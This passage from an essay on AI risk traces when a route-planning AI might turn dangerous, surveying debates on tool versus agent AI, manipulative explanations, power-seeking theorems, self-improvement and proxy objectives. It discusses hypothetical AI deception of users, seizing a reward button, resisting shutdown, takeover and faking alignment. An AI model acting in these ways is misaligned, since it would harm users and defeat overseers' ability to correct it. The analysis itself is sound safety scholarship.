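If a company can extend a planner just by connecting it to another service, the connection that lets the planner act is an obvious candidate for a tipping point. The planner gains that connection at step 5 of the series, which is where Karnofsky drew the line between a tool and an agent. Other writers have placed the danger in the system's model of people, in open-ended search or in self-improvement. A few doubt that any single change matters much.

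### From advising to acting

Karnofsky's argument, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, rests on the difference between displaying the best action and carrying it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can build a program that only displays the action. Such a program isn't maximising anything in the world, so nobody should expect it to deceive. It might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but a bad plan would do no harm until a person chose to follow it.

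One objection is that a program has to collect data before it can score anything, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool works from the data it has and can openly recommend collecting more. Once a particular kind of collection had proved safe, programmers could let the program do it without asking. On this account, the program would be allowed to act on its own in small steps, each after a trial period.

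Yudkowsky doubted that requiring human approval would give much protection once the questions became hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn to avoid losing the game, the true explanation is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. A more general planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. People would have to take such recommendations on trust. Yudkowsky didn't conclude that human approval is worthless, but admitted he had made little progress in working out exactly what it adds.

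The safeguard is also easy to remove. In the emails that followed their conversation, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn an adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying that action out. His example was a loop that keeps requesting the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to write, but worried more about a person using the adviser to seize power. He thought connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

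Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes the opposite view of what tempts people. It argues that nobody really wants good directions, because people want to be at their destination without driving. The first half of the essay is an economic argument based on Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. If human checking takes up a fraction h of the total time, improving everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose a planner takes one second to find a route and the user takes nine to read and confirm it. An infinitely fast planner would cut the total from ten seconds to nine, but removing the user would cut it to one. As the planner gets faster, the user accounts for a larger share of the remaining time.

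People may also stop improving the result. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which each team pairs a human with a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse.

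The second half of the essay argues that agents can be more capable than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does by taking no action except to answer, so it should never do worse if it can learn when to hold back. It can also do better, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question, and what experiment to run next. One commenter, who worked in high-frequency trading, accepted much of the economic argument but saw many possibilities between a program that only gives advice and one that is fully autonomous. Trading programs act without asking anyone, yet their owners tightly restrict what they can do. Similarly, a program can choose its own training examples without being allowed to book taxis or move money.

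Karnofsky himself became less confident in tools. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave two technical reasons in a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Modern learning methods also made it much harder to see how a program reached its answer, and he had been counting on that transparency. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their users want them, and argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent anyway.

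Gwern seems to have been right about where AI development was heading, but that doesn't make step 5 a tipping point. The same plan ranks highest whether a person or a program carries it out, so the failure mode need not change. The harm can change sharply, though, depending on how capable the existing planner is. Connecting a car to a mediocre route planner might cause crashes. Connecting bank accounts, email and laboratories to an adviser that already plans better than every human could do far more harm, even if it took the same few lines of code. *LLMs as a planning overhang* draws an unusual conclusion from this about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots: if people are going to build agents regardless, it might be safer to build them early, before the models become too good at planning.

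The planner affects the world before step 5, because drivers already act on its advice at step 2. Gwern describes them as becoming "appendages" of the program.

### Predicting the person who reads the answer

Yudkowsky's reply also contains an argument for an earlier tipping point, the step where the system begins to predict how people will respond. People can't check the answers to hard questions unaided, so a useful planning system has to explain its answers. It needs a criterion for choosing among the many possible explanations. Any sensible criterion refers to what the user will believe or do, so the system has to model the user. Searching for the best explanation then means searching for the words with the best effect on a person, and some of the best-scoring words may be manipulative.

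Yudkowsky tried several criteria for scoring explanations. If the program scores an explanation by how accurate the user's expectations turn out to be, it could produce the self-fulfilling prediction that kills the patient. If it scores the explanation by how good the outcome is, it might tell the user something false that leads to that outcome. Telling the program to "just make suggestions" doesn't avoid the problem, because a programmer still has to turn that instruction into a rule for selecting outputs.

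Commenters objected that this doesn't describe Google Maps, the program Karnofsky had started from, which neither has nor needs a model of the user. One said that Yudkowsky ought to be able to show how its algorithm could pose a threat. Another replied that the argument had always been about a general system, so what the real Google Maps does was irrelevant.

The remaining question is how hard a problem has to be before a simple planner isn't enough. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. It took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky inferred that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. The commenters were not convinced. Automated theorem provers have found results that humans hadn't,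 without doing anything much like human research, and many valuable problems are easier than that.

Tallinn had put the disagreement to Karnofsky as a dilemma. Either the "Google Maps AGI" is safe because it is well below human level at something crucial, such as predicting people, or it is a fully general question-answerer that seems safe only because everyone imagines it doing a narrow job. Karnofsky rejected the first description because he thought even a very intelligent system might be unable to predict individual humans precisely, much as humans can't predict a particular insect.

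A better answer to Yudkowsky is to keep the model of the user away from the score. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes between optimising for results and optimising for results given that the client takes a certain action (Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, devotes a chapter to this). Let V(a) be the value of action a, and P(a | m) the probability that the user takes it after seeing message m. The first kind of planner picks the message with the highest

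Σ P(a | m) V(a), summed over the actions a,

while the second picks the action with the highest V(a) and displays it in a fixed format.

Suppose a new route would save a driver ten minutes. Suppose also that 40 per cent of drivers take it when they see the plain facts, and 90 per cent do when they see a false report of a crash on their usual road. The honest message then saves an average of four minutes per driver, and the false one saves nine. The first planner counts this average, so it sends the false report. The second planner values the route at ten minutes whatever drivers believe, so it gains nothing by lying.

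Karnofsky's pseudocode for the Google Maps AGI is ambiguous about which planner he had in mind. As a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out, the function that predicts an action's outcome could be predicting what happens if humans carry out the action or what happens if the computer recommends it. The two are hard to distinguish in ordinary English.

On this account, the failure mode changes when developers start scoring the planner on how people respond to its messages, not when it merely knows a lot about people. In the series, this happens at step 3, when the harm is still small, and an engineer can look for it in the design. But avoiding it means giving up something useful, because the planner at step 3 used drivers' predicted responses to keep them from all taking the same highway. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems with perversely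 appealing messages. And separating the scores removes only the incentive to trick the user, so the second planner could still openly recommend a terrible plan.

### Open-ended search and distant goals

The third candidate is making the search for plans more powerful, a danger Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A planner searches possible plans for one that meets some criterion. A weak search mostly returns plans like those the designers had in mind, but a stronger one reaches plans that nobody thought of, some of which meet the criterion by harmful means. With enough search power, the result looks much like the plan of an agent that has the criterion as its goal, even though the programmers never meant to build such an agent. Gwern quotes Bostrom's view that dangerously "creative" plans appear once the software's abilities are high enough, and argues conversely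 that developers who want a planner that good have to let it consider such plans.

The trouble could also start during the search, before any human sees an answer. A program that plans how to plan might find that more computing time would help and take steps to get it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if a user asks for the best plan within the available resources, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well put the AI in charge of carrying it out.

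People who discussed Bostrom's book pointed out that many powerful searches are nothing like this. An engineer can pause an ordinary constraint solver halfway through and see exactly what it will do next, even without knowing what answer it will reach. Google Maps has a goal only in the sense that it arranges pixels to show a short route, and it has no goals for the rest of the world. These are good points about programs that search a fixed set of outputs, but they are less reassuring at step 6, where the system composes plans out of anything its tools can do, and even less so if the search happens inside a neural network that nobody can read.

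In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, questions whether strong planners have to pursue their goals so thoroughly. A strict utility maximiser always does whatever would best serve one fixed measure of value, given its beliefs. No physical system can do that much computation, so Grace describes a spectrum. It starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm, then one that also works the windows. A system far along the spectrum keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

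The machines on the spectrum all push towards the same temperature but differ in how widely they look for ways to reach it. Grace thinks developers could stop well short of the mining empire. A household robot could tidy the house reliably using a huge set of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, without looking for strange new ways to make it tidy. Companies have reasons to prefer something closer to that. If strong maximisers are hard to control, they will disappoint their owners in small ways long before they do so in large ones, and employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. Grace expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people, but sees no reason to expect it to go to the extreme.

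Grace argues that danger also requires long-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to save up for a better coach. Similarly, a route planner whose score ends with the trip has no long-term goals, but developers may introduce them, as they did at step 4 when they switched to monthly ratings.

### Would most goals lead to a search for power?

Bostrom's argument becomes much more alarming if nearly every goal leads to the same few harmful plans. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that resources and survival would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The next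 is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue them. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Only the strongest claim implies a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would be useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other things, such as fairness and other people's welfare. To establish the strongest claim, one has to show that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the loss of human control in order to achieve its goals.

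The best-known mathematical support comes from theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward R in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values the next moment compared with the present, so a γ near 1 means a long horizon. The theorems show that if one state's options include all of another's, after some relabelling, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most ways of assigning the rewards.

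A small example shows why this matters for switching a machine off. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and remain in either one. It tries to maximize the reward of the state it ends up in. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. If the room had nine states, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one assignment in ten.

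Thorstad objects to this counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave but where it can move among many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in eight assignments out of ten. So either most agents would choose Dreamland, which makes the danger easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the eight states are really one. But if an agent wouldn't count those states separately, we can't infer much about what it would do from the number of states it could reach by avoiding shutdown.

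Training also doesn't assign rewards to states at random, so the reward functions developers produce are not a random sample of all possible ones. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad finds little argument for this conjecture. Drexler points out that people who believe in instrumental convergence usually also believe that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, high intelligence can also go with a bounded goal that gives no reason to acquire power.

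Thorstad is less convincing in suggesting that capable models will understand human values too well to make such mistakes. Asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. That is the right answer, but a chat reply is poor evidence of how a system would act over months with real tools. The paper shows that nobody has proved the strongest claim, not that the claim is false. The claim also doesn't need to hold for most conceivable goals, only for the open-ended, long-term goals that make a general agent valuable to its owner, and the theorems can't settle whether it does.

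### Code that rewrites itself

The most direct answer Kruel received in 2012 was self-improvement. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection* imagined the system trying to improve itself and, as a side effect, turning the universe into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The commenter thought that people who picture a harmless general intelligence are picturing one that can think about anything but somehow always stops before reaching a dangerous thought.

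This answer rests on the fact that faster and better code helps with almost every task. If a system can include changes to itself in its plans, many of its good plans will therefore begin with such a change. Each improvement may make the next easier to find, and any of them might remove a safeguard that slows the system down. People could then lose the chance to correct it. Another commenter contrasted this with the creativity of a route planner. A driver who follows a strange route knows roughly what could go wrong, such as ending up in a dangerous neighbourhood, but someone who approves a strange change to the planner's own code may have no idea.

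Karnofsky replied that the owner could stop the process after a set number of rounds and use the result as a tool. More importantly, he doubted that self-improvement would come early enough to be the turning point. A chess program can improve by playing itself because its programmers know the rules and can simulate the game, but no one can simulate the whole world for a general system to practise in. The system would need a deep understanding of intelligence to judge whether a change had made it more intelligent in general. Karnofsky thought that a program capable of this could probably already design superweapons, and that an unscrupulous owner would ask for those first. If he was right, the danger would be present before step 7.

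Tallinn answered that improvement could begin before a general system was finished. Programmers use compilers, which translate code for a machine, to build better compilers, and early versions of an AI could help build later ones in the same way. The acceleration that developers described to Axios in August 2026 seems closer to Tallinn's picture than to one program rewriting itself overnight. That makes a single tipping point harder to find, because people and programs share the work and the programs' share can grow gradually.

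It is also uncertain whether a self-improving system would end up with a single consistent goal. A common argument is that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to repair them, and so moves towards the far end of Grace's spectrum. Grace gives an example to show that self-modification doesn't guarantee this. A system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones.

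### General ability without a general agent

Drexler thinks the series may never need to end in a general agent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* sums up his starting point as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?" A translation program could become far better than any human translator and still do nothing except translate.

Drexler describes how a collection of such programs could become general. People want AI to do tasks, and a separate service can do each one. AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing and testing networks, so services can automate it too. The collection can then develop new services, which lets it as a whole do more or less anything, including improve itself, without any single service having a goal that covers the world. Agents can exist in this picture as one kind of product among many.

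For the planner, this would mean a company never takes step 6. It would instead add a booking service, a calendar service and a service that writes new services, each with a limited job. A request to get to work on time would go through several of these, and engineers could inspect what they sent each other. Drexler argues that a system made of many agents doesn't behave like one big agent, even if each part is perfectly rational in its own small task.

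Drexler disagrees directly with Gwern. He argues in one chapter that general agents "offer no compelling value", because services could supply whatever they supply, and in another that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. Gwern expects competition to give them that incentive. Part of the disagreement is about which decisions are at stake. The argument from Amdahl's law is most persuasive where speed matters, as in trading or braking a car, but a head of government choosing a policy for the next decade loses little by spending a day on it. For everyday software, though, the evidence favours Gwern. Google gave Maps wider abilities by attaching a general-purpose model rather than the collection of specialists Drexler recommended, although the permissions around the model do resemble his bounded tasks.

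Drexler warns that services could empower malicious people, supply addictive products, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He also calls for more study of how agent-like behaviour might emerge from a collection of services. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he says he assumes that worries about agents are important.

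### Measurable targets and the exchange between Ngo and Christiano

There may also be no single dangerous step. In an influential essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which ordinary systems, all pursuing measurable targets, gradually reduce the influence of human reasoning over where society is heading. The numbers their owners measure improve as companies get better at manipulating customers and regulators, advisers at making investors feel they have had an impact, and police forces at creating a false sense of security.

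Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, took this as a claim about narrow, non-agentic systems and raised several objections. His main one was that exceptional claims need exceptional evidence, and little had appeared. He also argued that useful technology usually leaves people better able to steer events, as search engines did, even though their makers optimise for simple metrics. Large companies, in his view, are rarely so short of money that they must pursue a metric regardless of the harm, and governments can punish them if they do. He added that an automated economy would produce far more data about itself, which should make a disaster easier to notice.

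Ngo also argued that narrow systems couldn't do much of what the scenario requires. A police system that hides its failures would have to suppress surveys, anticipate journalists and overcome human objections over months or years. Developers can't easily train this behavior by trial and error, because the feedback comes too late. A system capable of it would need general reasoning and long-term plans, so it would be the misaligned agent people already worried about.

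Christiano's reply removed much of the disagreement. He hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency, and the systems he had in mind did understand the world in detail. By trial and error, he meant that people choose among systems they don't understand by seeing which ones score well. Ngo added a note to the original post saying he no longer fully endorsed that part. So the exchange doesn't support the idea that a collection of route planners, each as simple as the one at step 1, could cause a catastrophe. Christiano agreed that reasoning with no tendency to steer the future isn't a concern.

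They still differed over how such a tendency might develop. Ngo gave Facebook's newsfeed as an example of a system that pushes society towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which pushes the world towards more toast. Improving the feed wouldn't make it better at polarising people, because the effect is an accident of what it shows them today. A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions on different users and keeps the one that scores better, was closer to what worried him. Testing across more users and over longer periods would steer the future towards whatever the company was measuring. The outer loop at step 4 works in much the same way, and it doesn't require anyone to build a general agent first.

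The other crux was what a system learns from short training tasks. Christiano thought that a model trained to do well over one, ten and a hundred minutes might also do well over a thousand minutes. Ngo answered that if skills carry over to longer tasks, good aims might too, as they do when a person understands a vague instruction in an unfamiliar job. Christiano accepted the possibility but saw many ways a system could learn to work over longer periods while still pursuing the measurable target. Both treated this as an open empirical question.

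Finally, Ngo asked why people in such a world couldn't replace the bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might keep trying and failing, because the problem is hard or the world is changing too fast. He also thought the slow decline might end abruptly, when people tried to switch the systems off and couldn't.

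## The argument that improving software should not turn catastrophic

All of these candidates for a dangerous step face the objection that software usually improves, as programmers fix what goes wrong and people stop using the old version. Kruel raised it in 2013, over a year after asking about Google Maps, in a discussion under a LessWrong post by Rob Bensinger, who later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kruel wrote that software already understood and did what people meant better than it used to, and that later generations would do better still. Bensinger's side expected this series of improvements to end in a program that understood people superbly but did what they meant far worse than any program before it, and Kruel wanted to know what was supposed to happen in between.

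The argument is easier to test with its premises separated:

Premise 1: Each generation of software does what people mean better than the last.

Premise 2: Developers keep only the changes that work.

Premise 3: A system able to outwit people must understand them, including what they mean by a request.

The argument concludes that a late and sudden failure to do what people mean would reverse a long trend, so anyone who predicts such a failure needs to give a special explanation for it.

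Kruel thought advanced AI would be extremely dangerous in the hands of people with bad intentions. He also agreed that a program able to make itself vastly more powerful in a short time would be a threat, but he doubted that anyone could build one.

### Whether newer programs do what people mean

Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2012, in a passage that a user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection*. He observed that programmers often have no practical way to distinguish an "intelligent" program from a "Friendly" one, the Singularity Institute's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. As far as he knew, Watson's makers could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it answered as a well-informed person would. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, counted as intelligent to the extent that it helped people. If programmers call a program intelligent only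 when they approve of what it does, they may build good behaviour into any program they consider a success.

In a note at the top of Karnofsky's essay, the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, admitted that many of the criticisms were either correct or ones that the Institute had not yet addressed in clear writing. A commenter answered the point about Watson and Siri by arguing that each does one kind of task, so its outputs have to match only the small part of the programmer's values that the task involves, whereas a general system has to get all of them right. Kruel asked his question about Google Maps in reply. People judge Google Maps by its helpfulness too, and if programmers extended it gradually, they could keep judging it that way at every step.

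The claim that software steadily improves is weaker than it sounds. Autocorrect can change what someone has written, which a photocopier never does, and one person in the 2013 discussion reported that it had turned a text message into "We are terrorist." Another found that programs that try to guess what the user means are often more annoying than simple, predictable tools. The same commenter doubted that any realistic series of updates would give Google Maps an accurate model of its users and the goal of serving their wishes. That view was reasonable at the time, but Google has since connected Maps to a model that contains a great deal of information about what people mean.

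Kruel was using "understand" in a modest sense. A speech recogniser that transcribes 98 per cent of words correctly understands speech better than one that manages 95 per cent, even if neither knows what the words are about. By that standard, software has clearly improved. It is less clear how much of that improvement carries over to doing what people mean in unfamiliar situations. According to Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), the major benchmarks measure what AI can do, but none measures whether it does what the user means. The essay proposes a "Genie coefficient" to measure the distance between a request and the unspoken assumptions behind it. For example, someone who asks a friend for coffee assumes, without thinking to say so, that the friend won't bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger.

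More precise requests won't solve this, because no one can list every assumption. In a 1980s book on AI, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores gave the example of someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. Stronger models cheated less on a benchmark called SpecBench, which is some indirect evidence of improvement, but the first premise is still partly an impression.

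### What developers can see when they keep what works

Developers have a commercial reason to make programs do what people mean. *Using computers to find a cure*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that a genie which does what it is told, but not what its owner means, would be a worse product and sell for less. The essay describes how somebody might really use a powerful search program against cancer. The program can't do anything with the words "cure cancer". A programmer has to build a model of human cells and write a formula for the program to maximise, such as

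(share of cancer cells disrupted) × (share of healthy cells left working).

A drug that disrupts 90 per cent of the cancer cells and spares 80 per cent of the healthy ones scores 0.72. A poison that disrupts every cell scores zero, so maximising the score does not favour killing the patient to destroy the cancer.

One commenter objected that people had always worried about the programmer making a mistake in the formula, not about the machine misreading the English sentence. For instance, the formula would give a high score to a drug that spared every healthy cell in the model but stopped the heart in some way the model left out. Researchers would probably discover this in animal trials, correct the model and search again. Such correction works as long as people can try an answer on a small scale before relying on it. The commenter also asked whether everybody with such a program would be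 this careful. The essay's author replied, in effect, that the sensible way to use it is also by far the easiest.

Keeping what works gives less protection if a system's behaviour depends on how capable it is. Another comment under Bensinger's post gives the example of a reward button, which people press whenever an AI behaves well. Until the AI can outwit these people, it can get presses only by behaving well. After that, it may do better by taking control of the button.

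This could happen without any sudden jump in ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good behaviour earns the system 90 presses out of a possible 100. An attempt to seize the button earns all 100 if it succeeds and none if people stop it. If the chance of success is p, the attempt earns 100p presses on average, which is more than good behaviour earns only when p is above 0.9. As developers improve the system, p might rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.85. Each of these versions behaves well and does its work better than the last, so the developers keep it. Another ordinary improvement then raises p to 0.92, and trying to seize the button now earns more on average than behaving well.

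This is the kind of explanation Kruel asked for, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system chooses plans by how many button presses they will bring, and training with a button might not produce such a system. The second is that the developers miss the problem in testing, for example because they never put the system in a situation where seizing the button seems likely to work. Developers do sometimes hold a system back, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it shelved a model after alignment tests, but they can only reject the failures that their tests reveal.

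### Loosemore's "dumb superintelligence"

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore called a class of stories about misunderstood goals logically incoherent. In a well-known example, people program a superintelligent machine to make humans happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Muehlhauser had told a version of this story on the radio. In the version of the paper he posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore suggested that such a machine would notice the incoherence in its own design and change itself, becoming more stable and probably safer.

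Loosemore explained the incoherence in the discussion of Bensinger's post. The machine is supposed to understand enough to outwit the entire human race and see through every attempt to switch it off, yet it interprets "make humans happy" as allowing something that every human is telling it not to do. He saw no reason to expect a machine to pass all the difficult tests of understanding and fail this easy one.

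He distinguished this from a simpler argument, that a machine too dumb to understand friendliness would be too dumb to be dangerous. Alan Bundy comes closer to the simpler argument in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He thinks that any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these threaten individual people but not humanity. The planner that sends a driver onto a flooded road is an example, although even a dumb system can do great harm if enough people rely on it.

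Loosemore proposed that a machine check each plan against a huge number of constraints drawn from its knowledge of the situation. If a plan conflicted with the description of what people wanted, the machine would treat its goal code as faulty and shut down for adjustment. Critics asked how anyone would program the check. A strict version might shut the machine down whenever it tried something new, while a looser one would miss some of the plans people most wanted to stop.

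They also denied that a drastic change in behaviour has to be incoherent. One critic imagined a robot that has to fetch a guarded banana as quickly as possible. At first the robot persuades the guards to hand it over, or buys it from them. A smarter robot finds a path where nobody can see it and steals the banana. If somebody gives the robot a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. Its goal never changes, though someone watching might think that it had gone wrong at the last stage. The cannon gives it a new option that scores better than the harmless ones, as control of the traffic lights does for the route planner.

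Kruel also argued that an attempt to take over the world would probably fail, because the system would have to solve many hard problems and a team that got the system's goal wrong would presumably get other things wrong too. If the takeover had twenty stages, and the system had an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each right, it would succeed only about 36 per cent of the time.

But a program that can correct its mistakes about the world may not be able to correct a mistake in its goal. One commenter described a program that calculates the path of a tennis ball so that it can move a racket and hit the ball back. The program calculates the path perfectly, but somebody has put a wrong instruction after the calculation, so the racket avoids the ball every time. If the calculation were wrong, the racket would sometimes end up in the wrong place, and the program could use those errors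 to improve. The wrong instruction produces no such errors, because the program counts each miss as a success.

### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Bensinger's post makes the same distinction about intentions. A system can know exactly what people mean by a request and still choose its actions by some other standard. In the terms used for the route planner, the system picks the plan a with the highest

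E[M(a)],

the proxy score it expects, given everything it knows. Learning what drivers really want improves its predictions, including its predictions of when they will complain. But M is still minutes saved. A better understanding of drivers would reliably improve the system's behaviour if it chose plans by E[G(a)], its estimate of how well they serve the true objective. Somebody has to build it to do that.

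Kruel saw no reason why making a machine pursue what humans mean should be harder than making it pursue accurate beliefs and effective plans, which it would have to do to overpower humanity. Bensinger answered that it is relatively easy to build a system that pursues some goal, but hard to make it pursue the right one. When a system has false beliefs, its plans fail, and developers can use those failures to make it more intelligent. It is much harder to set up a process that rewards a system for increasingly correct answers to moral dilemmas.

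Timing adds to the difficulty, because programmers write the objective of the first version, the seed, before it understands much about people and while their own understanding is incomplete. By the time the system can explain what the objective should have been, it is already acting on the one they wrote. They could instruct it in advance to adopt better values once it understood them, but they would have to code that instruction too, including criteria for recognising better values. A mistake in the criteria would affect everything that followed. People can already write software but cannot fully state human preferences, and Bensinger expected systems to become good programmers before they became good at working out what humanity wants.

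This is persuasive for a system whose programmers write its objective by hand and can't change it later. One commenter questioned why anybody would build a system that way. Permanent goals may help programmers prove that the system is correct, but flexible goals make its mistakes easier to fix. In the seven-step series, the developers change how the planner is scored several times, and each change is a chance to use what the planner has learned about people. They lose that chance if the system begins to resist changes or does irreversible harm before the next one.

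### How language models changed the dispute

Developers build large language models in nearly the opposite order from the one Bensinger described. They first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it much of its knowledge of what people mean. They then train it to follow instructions, often by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind those people prefer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, made mistakes and invented facts, but it usually attempted the task the user intended.

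In the debates of 2023, optimists took this as evidence that the problem of the over-literal genie had not appeared, at least in chatbots. The common sense a model gained from text seemed to carry over to following instructions. In one dialogue from that year, an optimistic character describes telling GPT-4 to act as an obsessive pizza chef, then asking whether it would mind having its oven turned off for a week. It replied that it would, but when the user ordered it to obey, it did. The same character points out that a language model stuck repeating a phrase isn't skilfully pursuing a bad goal. Its abilities and its good behaviour have failed together, much as Kruel would have expected.

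A pessimistic character replies that the danger was never that AI would fail to understand human values. A model that writes an obedient assistant's lines has shown only that it can play that part, and with another prompt it would claim to be a cat or a rock. Obedience in a weak system also wouldn't show what a much stronger one would do once it could predict the results of its actions and choose among them.

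Participants also disagreed about what Bensinger originally meant. One thought he had warned that a machine would follow its written objective too exactly, against its makers' intentions. Another replied that this warning doesn't apply to language models, because nobody writes their objectives by hand, and that even for other systems it shows only that a disaster might happen.

Language models have weakened Bensinger's point about timing, because developers can now use a model's understanding of people while they are still shaping its behaviour. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and its developers then train it on the improved answers. This uses the model's grasp of ethics to change how it behaves.

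Bensinger's distinction between understanding and acting still applies. When people rate answers, the training score is their approval, which is a proxy. A model might learn to do what they mean, or to do whatever earns a high rating. In most conversations both lead to the same answer, so a long record of helpful replies can't show which the model has learned.

A commenter on the dialogue suggested that the outcome would depend on where new abilities come from. A model that imitates people, or learns which plans they approve of, gets both its skills and its limits from those people. If it fools them into approving a bad plan, it has learned a plan that doesn't work. But if developers reward a system for outcomes and let it find its own methods, it can become more capable through methods that no person has approved. For example, a route planner that imitates experienced taxi drivers will mostly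 use routes that some driver thought sensible, while the planner at step 4 can discover that driving dissatisfied users away increases its reward.

On this view, the success of chatbots is good evidence about systems that learn mainly from human examples and judgments, and weaker evidence about agents that learn by trial and error over long tasks. The commenter expected developers to eventually rely more on trial-and-error learning, since it could take a system beyond what people already know how to do.

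### Small errors in an objective

Training might leave a system with slightly wrong values. Grace argues that this need not be catastrophic because a range of values would be acceptable, whereas Bensinger described friendliness as an all-or-nothing target. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how a period of reflection went. If an AI's values fell within the human range, letting it determine the future would be no worse on average than leaving the future to some other human. Incentives may also keep some values outside that range in check, just as particularly evil people mostly behave because it is in their interest. Grace expects incentives to work less well on very capable systems.

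Grace uses d for the distance between human values and the values a system learns. Since d will never be exactly zero, the practical question is whether it is small enough. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile by imagining what would happen if somebody left out one part of it. Without boredom, for instance, the best possible future might be a single perfect moment repeated over and over. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but image generators that have learned from large numbers of photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and someone writing down human values from memory might similarly forget boredom, but a system learning from a great deal of data might well include it.

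Grace also finds it hard to describe values close enough to human ones to survive extensive training that would still lead to disaster. One example she suggests is a system that observes how little people do to change the world, concludes that they want it to stay as it is, and crushes every attempt to improve it.

The same essay gives two reasons why d could be large. First, whatever a system learns from a finite number of examples will contain some error. Second, training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. In that case the error would not be small, so the comparison with faces is not reassuring.

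The comparison is also less reassuring for planners, because a generator only has to produce a typical face, while a planner looks for the plan with the highest score. Suppose a planner judges plans as drivers would, except that it badly overrates one in a thousand. If it picks an acceptable plan more or less at random, it will rarely pick an overrated one. If it compares a million plans, about a thousand will be overrated, and one of them may well score highest. So the same small error can be harmless when a system compares few plans and serious when it compares many.

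## The mathematics of when optimising a proxy becomes harmful

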